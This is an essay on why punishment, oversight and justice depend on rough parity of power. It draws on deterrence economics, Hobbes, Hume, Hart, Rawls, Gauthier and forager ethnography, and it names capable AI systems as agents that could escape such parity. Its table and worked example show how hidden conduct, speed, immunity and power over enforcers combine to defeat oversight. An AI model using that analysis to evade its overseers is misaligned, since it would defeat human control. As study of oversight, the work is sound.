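# How human trust institutions depend on rough parity of power

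## What punishment and oversight need in order to work

People keep their word, pay their taxes and leave other people's property alone partly because others can make them regret it if they don't. Police forces, courts, auditors, parliamentary committees and village gossip all rely on this. Some political philosophers, from Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century to H. L. A. Hart in the twentieth, have argued that these arrangements depend on the fact that everyone else together could overpower any one person, however strong or clever. If they are right, some of what looks like good character results from a balance of force, and it may not carry over to an agent outside that balance, such as a dictator, a secret service or an AI system more capable than the people who supervise it.

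*Rough parity* is the condition in which no single agent can defeat or ignore the others acting together. It does not require people to be equals. It holds between one agent and an *enforcing coalition*, meaning the people or bodies who must act together to carry out a punishment. A modern state is enormously stronger than any of its citizens, but rough parity still holds because the citizen is the agent and the state's police, courts and prisons are the coalition. When the agent is the president of that state, the coalition consists of judges, legislators, army officers, voters and perhaps foreign governments. The president is physically no stronger than anyone else. His power comes from other people's obedience and depends on how many of them would withdraw it at once.

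A *power gap* is the amount by which an agent's power exceeds the combined power its overseers can use. The gap can be in force, information, speed or number, and each kind damages oversight at a different point.

### When a threat deters

The standard account of why threats work comes from a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. He argued that a person breaks a rule when the gain is larger than the expected punishment, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Entorf (2012), in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence*, illustrates this with a city parking space that costs 3 euros. If the fine for not paying is 20 euros and wardens catch one unpaid stay in ten, the expected fine is 2 euros, so a driver who cares only about money won't pay for the space. The city could get him to pay by catching him more than 15 percent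 of the time or by raising the fine above 30 euros.

This simple version has no place for time. A penalty ten years away worries most people less than the same penalty tomorrow, so a further factor belongs in the product. Write g for the gain from a violation and S for the *sanction*, which is any loss that others impose for breaking a rule, from ridicule to exclusion, fines, prison or death. Let p be the probability that the sanction follows, and d the discount for delay, which is 1 when the sanction is immediate and shrinks towards 0 as it recedes. The threat deters when

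g < d × p × S.

Suppose a violation brings a gain of 10, and the sanction is 50, imposed immediately (d = 1) with probability 0.4. The expected loss is 1 × 0.4 × 50 = 20, twice the gain, so the *deterrence condition* holds. It fails if the probability drops to 0.1, which reduces the expected loss to 5. It also fails if delay lowers d to 0.4 or if the sanction shrinks to 20, since either change reduces the expected loss to 8. All these quantities are as the agent perceives them, so a camera does not deter someone who is unaware of it.

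The criminologist Nagin points out in *Deterrence* that the probability of punishment, p, is the product of the chances of arrest, of prosecution after arrest, of conviction after prosecution and of a sanction after conviction. If all four chances are equal, each must be about 80 percent for p to reach 0.4. An agent who can reduce just one of them to 20 percent, say by frightening prosecutors, lowers p to about 0.1. In the example, the threat no longer works at that level, even though the police, judges and jailers do their jobs as well as before.

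Heavier sanctions can make up for a low probability of detection, up to a point. In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) compare a fine of 4,000 dollars with a 25 percent chance of detection to a fine of 10,000 dollars with a 10 percent chance. Both come to an expected fine of 1,000 dollars, but the second costs the state less in detection. They suggest the violator's wealth as the natural ceiling on fines, since nobody can pay more than he owns. Prison and death allow heavier sanctions, but these also have a limit. With p at 0.1, the coalition in the example needs a sanction above 100 to deter the agent. If the most it can impose on this particular agent is 50, no credible threat will deter it.

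### When enforcers act

Enforcers lose something when they punish, which the discussion so far has ignored. As a result, nobody may be willing to impose a sanction that everyone wants. The *enforcement condition* is that enforcers act only when each of them would lose less by punishing than by letting the violation pass.

An experiment described in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* isolates that choice. Four people start with equal endowments, and one of them, picked at random, may take half of what each of the others has. Each victim then decides alone whether to pay to reclaim the money. A single reclaimer restores everybody's endowment, but if nobody pays, the thief keeps everything taken. A victim has no financial reason to act if reclaiming would cost her more than she lost. Even when it would cost less, she does better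 if another victim pays. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* calls this the second-order free-rider problem. People who obey the rule but leave punishment to others do better than those who punish, because punishing takes effort and may provoke retaliation. Self-interested enforcers therefore won't act unless the enforcement condition holds, and even then they may still wait for each other.

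Each punisher expects to lose less when more people join in, and that loss can fall more than proportionally. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd et al., 2010) models a group whose members first signal, at some loss to themselves, that they are willing to punish, and then punish only if enough others signal too. If n of them punish, each expects to lose k/nᵃ, where k is what a lone punisher would lose. When a is above 1, even their combined loss shrinks as more people join, because, Boyd et al. argue, a greatly outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt any of the punishers.

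If a is 2, the benchmark value, and k is 50, five punishers would each lose 2 by confronting an offender. If each member of the group would also lose 2 by letting the violation pass, punishing is not worth it. Six punishers would each lose about 1.4, so they act. If the target is strong enough that confronting him alone would mean a loss of 200, ten punishers would each lose 2, so it takes eleven. A group with ten available enforcers therefore punishes the weaker offender but not the stronger one.

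A target strong enough to hurt every member of a crowd at once also removes the advantage of numbers. In the limit, the exponent a is 0 and each enforcer bears the full k, however many take part. Boyd et al. concluded that punishment could spread through a population even when punishers started out rare, but that result depends on violators not punishing in return. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014), a later computational study, found that punishment does not spread when they can.

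In the model, a coalition that is one member short of its threshold does not punish at all. The probability of a sanction drops to zero, even if everybody knows who the offender is.

### Where a power gap enters

The table shows how large each kind of gap must be to defeat deterrence in the worked example, where the gain is 10 and the expected loss is 20, if nothing else changes. Three of the gaps have names. An *information gap* is the difference between what an agent knows about its own conduct and what its overseer can find out without the agent's help. *Enforcement swamping* occurs when the number of violators grows but the capacity to punish them doesn't, so each violator's risk of punishment falls. *Oversight lag* is the time between a harmful act and the first moment an overseer can stop or reverse it.

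| The agent's advantage | What it changes | Deterrence fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden conduct (information gap) | lowers p | p is 0.2 or less |
| Large numbers (enforcement swamping) | lowers p | p is 0.2 or less |
| Speed (oversight lag) | lowers d | d is 0.5 or less |
| Immunity, legal or practical | lowers S | S is 25 or less |
| Capability to gain more | raises g | g is 20 or more |
| Capability to hurt enforcers | raises each enforcer's cost | too few will act, so p is 0 |

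An agent can escape deterrence without reaching any of these limits, because the terms multiply and modest advantages combine into a large one. Lowering only p from 0.4 to 0.3, d from 1 to 0.8, or S from 50 to 40 leaves the expected loss at 15 or 16, well above the gain. Making all three changes reduces it to 9.6, which is below the gain, so the agent benefits from the violation. An overseer who checks secrecy, speed and immunity separately and finds each tolerable can therefore still misjudge their combined effect.

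### Certainty, speed and severity in practice

Actual offenders do not respond equally to the probability and the size of a sanction, although doubling either has the same effect in the formula. Entorf reports a review of twenty cross-sectional studies in which the median estimate linked a 10 percent rise in the probability of punishment to about 7 percent less crime, and a 10 percent rise in severity to about 4 percent less. Cause and effect are hard to separate in such studies because crime rates also influence punishment. The estimates also combine the effect of the threat with the crime prevented by keeping offenders in prison.

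Better-designed studies tend to show a wider gap between the effects of certainty and severity. Nagin recounts that after German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible patrols, changed less. Wartime occupation is an unusual setting, but studies of peacetime changes in police presence point the same way. The evidence that severity deters crime is much weaker. In Florida, penalties rise markedly at eighteen, when offenders pass from juvenile to adult courts, but researchers found no drop in offending at that age distinguishable from zero. Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension in particular is the deterrent, since the evidence on certainty barely covers the later stages of prosecution and sentencing. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, likewise find considerable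 evidence that crime responds to police and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

One explanation, from Nagin, is that arrest alone can make a person lose friends, family approval, work and social standing, and that these losses may far exceed the official penalty. Much of S therefore comes from people who hold no office, and begins as soon as they learn of the arrest. This matters for power gaps because an agent who does not need their goodwill escapes that part of the sanction.

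The evidence on the speed of punishment is thin and rather surprising. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, studied speed cameras in a Czech town where a backlog delayed some tickets by as long as three months. The researchers later had the office process tickets in random order. Receiving a ticket made drivers 34 to 44 percent less likely to speed, and the delay made no detectable difference to this effect, though late tickets did lower the rate of prompt payment by 7 to 9 percent. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, a laboratory experiment, also found that deterrence did not decline steadily as sanctions were delayed longer. So d may matter less over weeks, for small fines, than the formula implies. But discount rates don't capture the harm done during the delay, since a driver goes on speeding until the ticket arrives. If an agent can do grave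 or irreversible harm in that time, this problem could outweigh everything else.

These findings suggest that an agent that can hide its conduct weakens deterrence by more than the arithmetic implies, because heavier penalties are a poor substitute for detection. But nearly all the offenders in these studies were people the state could easily punish once it had found them, so the findings offer no direct evidence about an agent that can't be punished even when everyone knows what it did. Entorf also describes a meta-analysis of 700 studies that found the deterrence model fit speeding, tax evasion and fraud well, but manslaughter and drug dealing hardly at all.

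### Deterrence, prevention and restraint

Threats are only one way to stop a violation. Another is physical prevention, such as a vault door or a revoked password, which limits what an agent can do, whatever it wants or expects. A locked door works even on a burglar who does not fear punishment. Criminologists call it incapacitation when prison keeps people from committing crimes, and they count this separately from deterrence. A third way is *internalised restraint*, which means keeping a rule because one accepts it, whether or not one expects a sanction.

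Diplomats' parking in Manhattan shows how much restraint can do without punishment. Until late 2002, New York routinely ticketed the cars of United Nations diplomats, but immunity shielded them from any penalty for not paying. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, counted more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in about five years. On Becker's account, diplomats from every mission should have parked wherever they liked. Kuwait's diplomats came close, with about 249 unpaid tickets each per year, but those from the Scandinavian countries, Canada and Japan had none. Diplomats from countries that surveys rate as more corrupt had significantly more unpaid tickets, which Fisman and Miguel take as a sign of the norms diplomats brought from home.

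Then the US State Department allowed the city to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid tickets, and unpaid violations fell by about 98 percent. Some of the fall may reflect diplomats who kept parking illegally but started paying, since the data cover only unpaid tickets. Even so, a fairly mild sanction affected behaviour more than differences in national norms did.

A power gap need not affect deterrence, prevention and restraint alike. Diplomatic immunity removed the threat of a fine, but a steel bollard would still have stopped an ambassador's car. An agent that conceals its conduct has little to fear from threats, but a locked door may still stop it. An agent strong enough to break the door may still be deterred if it depends on other people for something they can withhold. Restraint does not require superior force at the moment of temptation, so it is the natural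 hope where deterrence and prevention fail. The diplomats give reason for caution, because their violations became more frequent the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was especially large among those from the least corrupt countries.

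## Rough equality as a premise of justice, from Hobbes to Hart

The idea that people behave justly only towards those who can hurt them is much older than the economics of deterrence. Plato set it out in *The Republic* in the fourth century BC through Glaucon, a character who wants Socrates to refute it. Glaucon says that people would most like to wrong others and go unpunished, and would least like to be wronged without any chance of revenge. Most are too weak to do the first or prevent the second, so they settle for laws. He adds that a man strong enough to do wrong with impunity would be mad to agree to them.

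Glaucon then tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. If a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, Glaucon claims, both would take whatever they liked. The ring reduces the probability of a sanction to zero by creating a complete information gap, not by making its owner stronger. Socrates spends much of the rest of the book making a case for internalised restraint, arguing that injustice damages the soul of whoever commits it, so a just man has reason to stay just even with the ring on.

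The historian Thucydides reports that the Athenians who sailed against the island of Melos in 416 BC asked the islanders to leave justice out of the discussion. In Richard Crawley's translation, *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914), they say that "right, as the world goes, is only in question between equals in power". The Melians replied that Athens might itself be defeated one day and would then want the protection of the rules it was breaking. The Athenians took the city anyway, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. About ten years later Athens lost its fleet to Sparta, and Xenophon, another Greek historian, writes that nobody in the city slept that night for fear of being treated as Athens had treated Melos. Sparta spared the Athenians, but the Melians had been right that a power gap can close.

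The view that justice binds only equals combines three claims that need different kinds of support. The *origin claim* is that rules of justice arise because people are roughly equal in power. The *stability claim* is that these rules last, and people can enforce them, only while rough parity holds. Both are about causes, so history or experiments could count against them. The *obligation claim* is that people owe justice only to their rough equals, which no observation of behavior could settle. The Athenian phrase "as the world goes" could be a prediction or an excuse. Glaucon's story describes what people would do with the ring, but not whether they would be wronging anyone.

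### Hobbes and the power to kill

Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) with the English Civil War fresh in mind. His argument for government starts from a claim about equality.

1. People are nearly equal in their power to kill. The weakest can kill the strongest, either in secret or by joining with others who are in the same danger.
2. Because their abilities are similar, so are their hopes. When two people want something that they can't both have, neither gives way, and they become enemies.
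3. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to join forces and take it, perhaps with his liberty or his life. The attackers then face the same danger from someone else.
4. The most reasonable defence is to strike first, and to go on mastering people until nobody left is a threat. Even those who would be content with little must do this, because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake.
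5. Without a power that everyone fears, people therefore live in a state of war, by which Hobbes means a known readiness to fight, with or without actual battles. Nobody has much reason to farm, build or trade.
6. Fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life give each person a reason to surrender the right to do as he likes, provided the others surrender theirs. Anyone who did so alone would make himself prey.
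7. Promises have no strength without force behind them, so people must authorise one person or assembly to enforce them all.

In Hobbes's account, equality causes the war, because nobody is weak enough to give up competing. It also gives everyone a reason to end the war, because nobody can win it. In the chapter *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, he writes that if there had been a man of "Power Irresistible", such a man would have had no reason not to rule everyone else by that power, at his own discretion. Hobbes also bases God's right to rule on omnipotence, and denies that it rests on gratitude for having been created.

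Hobbes's first step contains two different dangers. An assassin needs no allies, so even a lone weakling can make a strong man afraid. An alliance needs numbers and coordination, and Hobbes later explains how it can fail. No fixed number of people is enough for safety, because safety depends on how they compare with the enemy. If each follows his own judgement, they get in one another's way, and a few people who agree can defeat them all. This is close to the threshold problem in the models of punishment described earlier.

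Some scholars think Hobbes meant equality of right rather than equality of power. Meier (2018), in *Democratic Tendencies in Hobbes’s Leviathan*, argues that people can generally reason about their own ends and that, without a universal standard of human perfection or a recognised authority, each must be free to do so. She reads his ninth law of nature, which tells everyone to acknowledge others as equals, as a real condition on how a state treats its subjects. The law's wording partly supports her, because Hobbes says that people must grant equality even if nature has made them unequal. But his reason is that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, and their refusal matters only if they are dangerous. Together with the remark about irresistible power, this makes it hard to remove power from his argument.

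The last step creates a new difficulty because it puts the sovereign above the parity with which the argument began. He commands everybody's combined strength, and Hobbes also exempts him from the agreement. Subjects covenant only with one another, so he can't be in breach. Since every subject has authorised everything he does, none of them can accuse him of injustice or justly punish him. If someone did accuse him of breaking a promise, there would be no judge over both parties, and the dispute would again be settled by force. John Locke objected in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that on this view people protect themselves from polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions.

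Some parity still survives, because a sovereign, like a president, depends on other people's obedience. Hobbes also holds that nobody can give up the right to resist someone trying to kill him, and *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature* lists rebellion as the natural punishment for negligent government. A ruler whom nobody may justly punish can therefore still be overthrown. How much the threat of rebellion restrains him depends on whether his subjects can act together, which experiments and game-theoretic models can test better than Hobbes could.

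### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argues that justice exists only because it is useful, not because of a founding contract. He tests this by imagining changes to people's circumstances, one at a time. If goods were unlimited, or if everyone cared about other people as much as about themselves, nobody would have thought of property. After a shipwreck or in a starving city, survivors may take what they need, because respecting property would no longer keep them alive. A good man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with any sword he finds, whoever owns it. Hume concludes that when justice stops being useful, people are no longer obliged to follow it.

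Hume then turns to unequal power. He imagines that we live among creatures who are rational, but so much weaker than us in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could hold no property against our will. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would protect them. He says rules of justice would be useless here because no inconvenience would ever follow from exercising such secure power.

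Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, reads Hume as restricting true society to people who are roughly equal and whose interests help determine the conventions that give rise to duties of justice. On this reading, the powerless lose out well before anyone needs to enforce a rule, because people form these conventions by adjusting to one another, and nobody has to adjust to a creature that can't object.

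Hume thinks that our position with regard to animals is plainly the one he has imagined. But he says that the great superiority of Europeans over the Indians in America "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them, which suggests that the Europeans mistook a large advantage for an absolute one. The example also weakens his reliance on humanity to protect those whom justice doesn't cover, since by his own account the Europeans threw off the restraints of both.

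His third case is women, who he says are reduced to something like slavery in many nations. He writes that men everywhere could keep them there by force if they stood together, but that women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" through charm and persuasion. The explanation is condescending and historically doubtful, but it identifies how a weaker party can sometimes divide a coalition it could never beat in a fight, which Hobbes's picture of assassins and alliances leaves out.

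### Hart's five truisms

In *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart asks which rules any society must have if its members want to survive. He derives his answer from five facts, which he calls truisms. People are vulnerable to attack, so they need rules against violence. They are approximately equal in power. Their altruism is limited, so they need rules, but they have enough of it to be able to keep them. Food, clothes and shelter are scarce, so people need some form of property, and because they divide their labour they also need promises. Finally, people's understanding and strength of will are limited, so some will cheat unless an organisation stops them. None of these facts is a necessary truth. If people grew shells that made them immune to attack, for example, an obvious reason for forbidding killing would disappear.

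Hart uses "approximate equality" to mean that no individual is so much more powerful than others that he could dominate them without help for more than a short time, though people differ in strength and agility, and still more in intellect. "Even the strongest must sleep at times", and loses his superiority while he does. Everyone is therefore better off under a system of mutual forbearance and compromise, though it is sometimes irksome, than under unrestrained aggression. Hart adds that there might have been people who were immensely stronger than the rest and needed less sleep, and that they would have had much to gain from aggression and little from compromise. An AI system doesn't sleep, so it would not have this particular vulnerability.

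Hart also relies on rough equality to explain how sanctions can work. He thinks that when people are roughly equal in power, those willing to help enforce the rules will normally outnumber any likely combination of offenders and be stronger together. Most of them would obey for other reasons, and sanctions reassure them that cheats won't take advantage of them. But if some people were vastly more powerful, offenders might be stronger than the law's supporters, and trying to punish them would be at least as dangerous as their crimes. The weak would then submit to the strong on the best terms they could get, in return for protection, and the strong would watch each other warily and occasionally fight.

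Hart's evidence is the behaviour of states. For centuries, he says, some states have been so much stronger than others that organised sanctions were impossible, and international law has been confined to matters that states do not regard as vital. David Lefkowitz, in *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*, defends Hart's comparison of international law to a simple society, which has rules of conduct but no legislature, compulsory courts or central sanctions.

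The comparison doesn't isolate inequality as the cause. States are also few, and they may need a common power less than individuals do. Hobbes noticed that kings face each other like gladiators, with forts and spies along their borders, but he thought this caused less misery than war between individuals because it protected the industry of their subjects.

Hart wondered whether atomic weapons, once available to all, would equalize power among states and make international law more like criminal law. Nine states now have them. These states have generally been careful about fighting one another, but no court can make any of them obey, and five of them can veto enforcement action by the United Nations Security Council. Hobbes began with people's ability to kill even the strongest, which gives everyone a reason for caution. Hart's account of sanctions also requires a coalition that can punish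 an offender without being ruined, and nuclear weapons make such a coalition harder to achieve.

### Rawls and Gauthier on what is owed

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls lists the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary. One is that people have roughly similar powers, or at least that nobody can dominate the rest and that others can block anyone's plans by uniting. Rawls says he largely follows Hume, and he also refers to Hart.

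Unlike Hume, Rawls asks which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or strength. A strong person who doesn't know he is strong can't use his strength to bargain, and he has reason to protect the weak in case he is one of them. Rawls expressly rejects the idea that people should receive shares in proportion to the threats they can make. He argues that people are entitled to justice because they have the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good, which they can have without being able to threaten anyone. Parity therefore helps explain when questions of justice arise in his theory, but it isn't meant to determine who is entitled to justice.

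In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defends the obligation claim by arguing that a moral constraint is rational only if each party does better by accepting it than by going without agreement. Suppose two neighbours each get a payoff of 3 by working separately and 6 by cooperating. Either could gain for a while by cheating, but Gauthier thinks people can often tell who is disposed to cheat and refuse to deal with them. A known cheat then gets 3 instead of the 6 that a reliable partner gets.

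Now suppose that one neighbour becomes strong enough to take 8 by force without risk of reprisal. His *outside option*, which is what he can fall back on if he refuses to deal with the other, is now 8. Cooperating for 6 would lose him 2, so on this theory he has no reason to do it. Gauthier accepts this result, writing that among unequals one party may benefit most by coercing the other and would have no reason to refrain. He also accepts that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

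He softens this in two ways. Complementary abilities can replace equal ones, because a strong party has reason to deal fairly with the weak if it needs something they can provide only willingly. He also refuses to let anyone bargain with what they gained by coercion. He imagines masters who free their slaves, hoping to get the same services by agreement without the effort of using force. The freed slaves have no reason to keep terms that only force had produced. The argument is good where coercion takes considerable effort, but masters who could coerce their slaves with almost none would never have started negotiating.

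| Whose view | Does equality explain why rules arise? | Does it keep them stable? | Does it decide who is owed justice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucon | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Hobbes | Yes | Yes, until a sovereign takes over the task | Largely, since irresistible power gives a right to rule |
| Hume | Yes, by making justice useful | Implied | Yes, though the weak are owed gentle treatment |
| Hart | Yes, as a reason for having them | Yes, by making sanctions workable | No |
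| Rawls | Yes, as a background condition | Partly, but he relies more on a sense of justice | No |
| Gauthier | Yes, as a reason for accepting them | Yes | Yes, unless abilities are complementary |

### The objections of Barry and Nussbaum

Brian Barry attacked the obligation claim in a 1978 essay on justice and future generations, who have no power over the living. He pointed out that people usually think justice matters especially where power is very unequal. His book *Theories of Justice* (1989) distinguishes justice as mutual advantage, whose terms reflect what each side could get without an agreement, from justice as impartiality, whose terms must be acceptable to everyone regardless of bargaining power. Barry thought that Rawls had tried to combine the two and that they were incompatible.

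Hume's example of the conquest of America shows what follows if justice depends on the ability to retaliate. Settlers would have owed their neighbours justice while the two sides were evenly matched, and less of it as guns and disease shifted the balance. An army could cancel its duties of justice to a people by disarming them. Hume could reply that the Europeans' advantage was never absolute, but what they owed would still depend on how thorough the conquest was.

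Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), concentrates on disability, poorer nations and animals. She argues that social contract theories conflate who designs a society's principles with whom those principles are for. Someone with a severe cognitive disability may be unable to bargain, and her care may always cost more than she can produce, but the principles can still be for her. Nussbaum objects that Rawls worked out his principles for citizens who can cooperate fully over a whole life, and postponed the case of severe disability. She begins instead from what a dignified life requires, including health, bodily safety and relationships, and extends a version of this to animals. In her view, cruelty to an animal violates something it is entitled to, and isn't only a failure of compassion.

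A defender of Hume can reply that he thought we owe the weak gentle treatment. But he also said that the weak creatures he imagined could own nothing and would have to surrender whatever we wanted, so they would lose a lot even under a kind master. Gauthier's deeper reply is that calling a constraint a duty doesn't give the strong a reason to accept it if they have none of their own. The dispute comes down to whether a duty must serve the interests of the person it binds. Barry says no, because people can also want to act on terms that others could not reasonably reject. Barry's side seems stronger, because it is much clearer that an army can wrong people it has disarmed than that every duty must benefit the person it binds.

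None of this refutes the stability claim. A refutation would require cases in which the strong reliably kept the rules even though nobody could have forced them to. Barry and Nussbaum instead offer cases in which the strong have duties to the weak, and the treatment of conquered peoples shows that such duties can go unmet when nobody can enforce them.

The protection that many societies give to disabled people and animals who can't protect themselves, which seem to be more promising counterexamples, still depends on third parties with power over the abuser. A nurse who assaults a helpless patient has to reckon with her employer, the police and the courts. Laws against cruelty to animals work the same way, with people enforcing them against other people. The victim doesn't have to belong to the group that enforces the rules. Hume's creatures were in a worse position because he imagined them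 facing all of humanity, with no third party to take their side.

Hart makes the same separation. He writes that a viable society must offer mutual restraint to some of its members but, unfortunately, needn't offer it to all, and his examples include slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa. Whether a dominant group can keep another in permanent inferiority depends on its means of coercion and discipline and on how well its victims can organise. Hart says that such domination offends against morality and justice, but he doesn't suggest that it must therefore collapse. Courts and officials can even make domination easier by letting those in charge oppress people whose support they don't need.

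The stability claim needs one qualification. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), Barry argued that terms which merely reflect the balance of power will come under pressure whenever the balance changes, so parity without conviction produces something more like a truce. Hart would largely agree, since he thinks that a legal system is most stable when people feel morally bound by it, and that nobody can build a coercive system unless enough people support it voluntarily. Rough parity doesn't create this voluntary support, though it lets the people who give it restrain those who don't. Nussbaum's principles also depend on motivation, because they ask for more benevolence than a contract between self-interested parties would. She therefore ends her book by discussing how societies might cultivate that benevolence.

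Both camps assume that ordinary people can combine against their strongest member. Hart treated this as obvious. Hobbes's evidence for life without a common power came from civil wars and from what he had heard about "the savage people in many places of America", who he believed had no government beyond small families. Anthropologists have since lived among people without chiefs or police and recorded how they respond to a man who tries to dominate them.

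## How forager bands hold down their strongest members

Most of the evidence comes from foragers, people who live by hunting and gathering in bands of about 30 to 50 that move camp several times a year. Some bands have a headman, but he leads by persuasion rather than by giving orders. Among the Assiniboine of North America, the headman was usually the poorest man in camp because he had to be generous.

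Anthropologists used to attribute this equality to circumstances, for instance that people who carry everything they own can't become rich. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argued that followers create it on purpose by dominating their leaders. In a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, the ordinary members of a group jointly hold down anyone who tries to rise above them. Boehm thought such a group still has a hierarchy, with the ordinary members on top.

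Boehm had argued this since 1982, after fieldwork among the Navajo and conversations with Jean Briggs, an anthropologist who had lived with the Utku, an Inuit band in northern Canada. His argument also offered a solution to a puzzle that another anthropologist, Bruce Knauft, pointed out in 1991. The African great apes live in groups with dominant individuals, and people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states have powerful rulers, but mobile foragers have neither. If humans lived like these foragers for most of their history, they seem to have lost the desire to dominate and then regained it within a few thousand years. Boehm answers that people never lost it. They like to dominate and hate to be dominated, and in a small band those who would be dominated can resist together.

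This equality holds between heads of households, none of whom can give orders to another. It often does not extend to relations within the household, where men may dominate their wives. When a scientist visiting Tierra del Fuego refused to believe that the Ona, who foraged there, had no chiefs, an Ona man named Kankoat politely told him that they had many: "The men are all captains and all the women are sailors." The coalition that enforces equality protects its own members, much as Hart said of societies in general.

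### From gossip to execution

The 1993 paper surveyed 48 societies, including tribes that farm or herd as well as foragers. Boehm's later book, *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), used a somewhat larger sample. He explains that it was not a statistical sample because good descriptions were too rare. Scores of books on foragers produced only a few dozen usable reports. He looked for any account of followers trying to restrain a leader or a bully, favoured the better ethnographies, and estimates that he covered about half of those in English or French. He also looked for small societies in which one person held real authority.

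The table shows where he found each kind of sanction among foragers.

| Sanction | Examples | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism and ridicule | !Kung, Hadza and Mbuti (Africa), Paliyan (India) | Paliyans mocked men who claimed to speak for the gods, and mocked the gods too |
| Disobedience | Utku and Arapaho (North America), Birhor (India) | The Arapaho let a chief keep his title and ignored him |
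| Ostracism | Utku, Mbuti, Aranda (Australia) | The Aranda sent away for several weeks a man who had usurped ritual rights |
| Desertion | Apache and Southern Ute (North America), Batek (Malaysia) | The Batek moved away from belligerent men |
| Removal from office | Coeur d'Alene and Assiniboine (North America) | The Assiniboine could overthrow a mean or stingy chief |
| Execution | Inuit, !Kung, Aboriginal Australians | Inuit bands chose someone to kill a repeat murderer |

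Boehm considered the reports too few to calculate rates. He says only that execution appears on three continents and desertion on two, and that he believes the whole range of sanctions is universal or nearly so among mobile foragers. Because he was searching for sanctions, his survey is good evidence that unrelated peoples use them but poor evidence of how often they fail. Garfield and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, coded a more systematic sample of 131 societies, but they covered offences such as adultery and cowardice in war, not bullying.

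Gossip comes before any of the sanctions in the table. In a camp of a few dozen people, it lets everyone keep track of everyone else's conduct, which keeps the information gap small. People know the others are talking about them, and most adjust their behaviour before anyone has to confront them.

A band may ridicule a hunter before he has done anything wrong. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert in southern Africa, a man who has killed a large animal is supposed to sit down quietly and, when asked, say he saw nothing, or maybe something tiny. The people who help him carry the meat home complain loudly about being dragged out for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills much meat starts to think of other people as his servants, and that someday his pride will make him kill somebody. He said they insult the young man's meat to "cool his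 heart and make him gentle."

The !Kung also have a rule that gives the best hunter less reason for pride. Whoever owns the first arrow to hit the animal has the right to distribute the meat, and men constantly trade arrows, so the owner may not even have been on the hunt. James Woodburn, who lived with the Hadza of Tanzania, described similar levelling customs in *Egalitarian Societies* (1982). Hadza men spend much of their time gambling for arrows, knives and other goods, which keeps these goods circulating and makes it hard for anyone to accumulate much. These customs work more like prevention than punishment, because they limit what a successful man can build up.

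Disobedience and desertion take little courage or coordination, because a follower can ignore an order or join relatives in another band without confronting anyone or waiting for others to act first. Every follower can leave, and a leader who relies only on people's willingness to listen has no power over those who do. When Geronimo's campaigns became nearly suicidal, his Apache followers stopped following him.

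These milder measures stop working when a man frightens people so much that nobody dares speak first. He is usually a repeat killer or a shaman whom people believe can kill by magic. Lee recorded one such case in *The !Kung San* (1979). A man called /Twi had killed before, and people agreed that he had to die. An attacker shot him in the hip with a poisoned arrow in broad daylight and fled. /Twi then stabbed a woman in the face with a spear and shot her husband when he came to help her. The others took cover and shot back, and nobody took /Twi's side. When he was too weak to fight, they fired arrows into him until, as a witness put it, he looked like a porcupine. Men and women then stabbed the body with spears, which Lee understood as a way of sharing responsibility.

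Boehm mentions the case as an example of a botched execution. It also illustrates the enforcement condition, because even a lone man with a poisoned wound could hurt several people, and somebody had to risk shooting first.

Early Scandinavian explorers in Greenland described an apparent exception, a physically powerful Inuit shaman who had killed repeatedly and whose frightened group treated him with great respect. Boehm suggests that the group dealt with him after the explorers left, or that Greenland was unusual. Both are possible, but he has no evidence for either, and few anthropologists stayed with a band long enough to see how such a man's dominance ended. Many of the recorded executions also come from stories people told about the past. Boehm adds that colonial governments probably suppressed executions, so visitors would have seen fewer of them than had once occurred.

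### Why the coalition wins cheaply

The stronger person usually wins an ordinary fight, but weapons that kill at a distance make strength matter less. Boehm argues in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic* that hunting weapons made men more equal because weaker men could use them effectively, which made rebellion relatively safe. Woodburn made the same point about the Hadza. Every man owns a bow and poisoned arrows meant for large game, and can shoot an enemy who is asleep in camp or alone in the bush, however strong that enemy is. A bully has the same weapons, but he has to sleep, as Hart observed, and he doesn't know which of his neighbours to watch.

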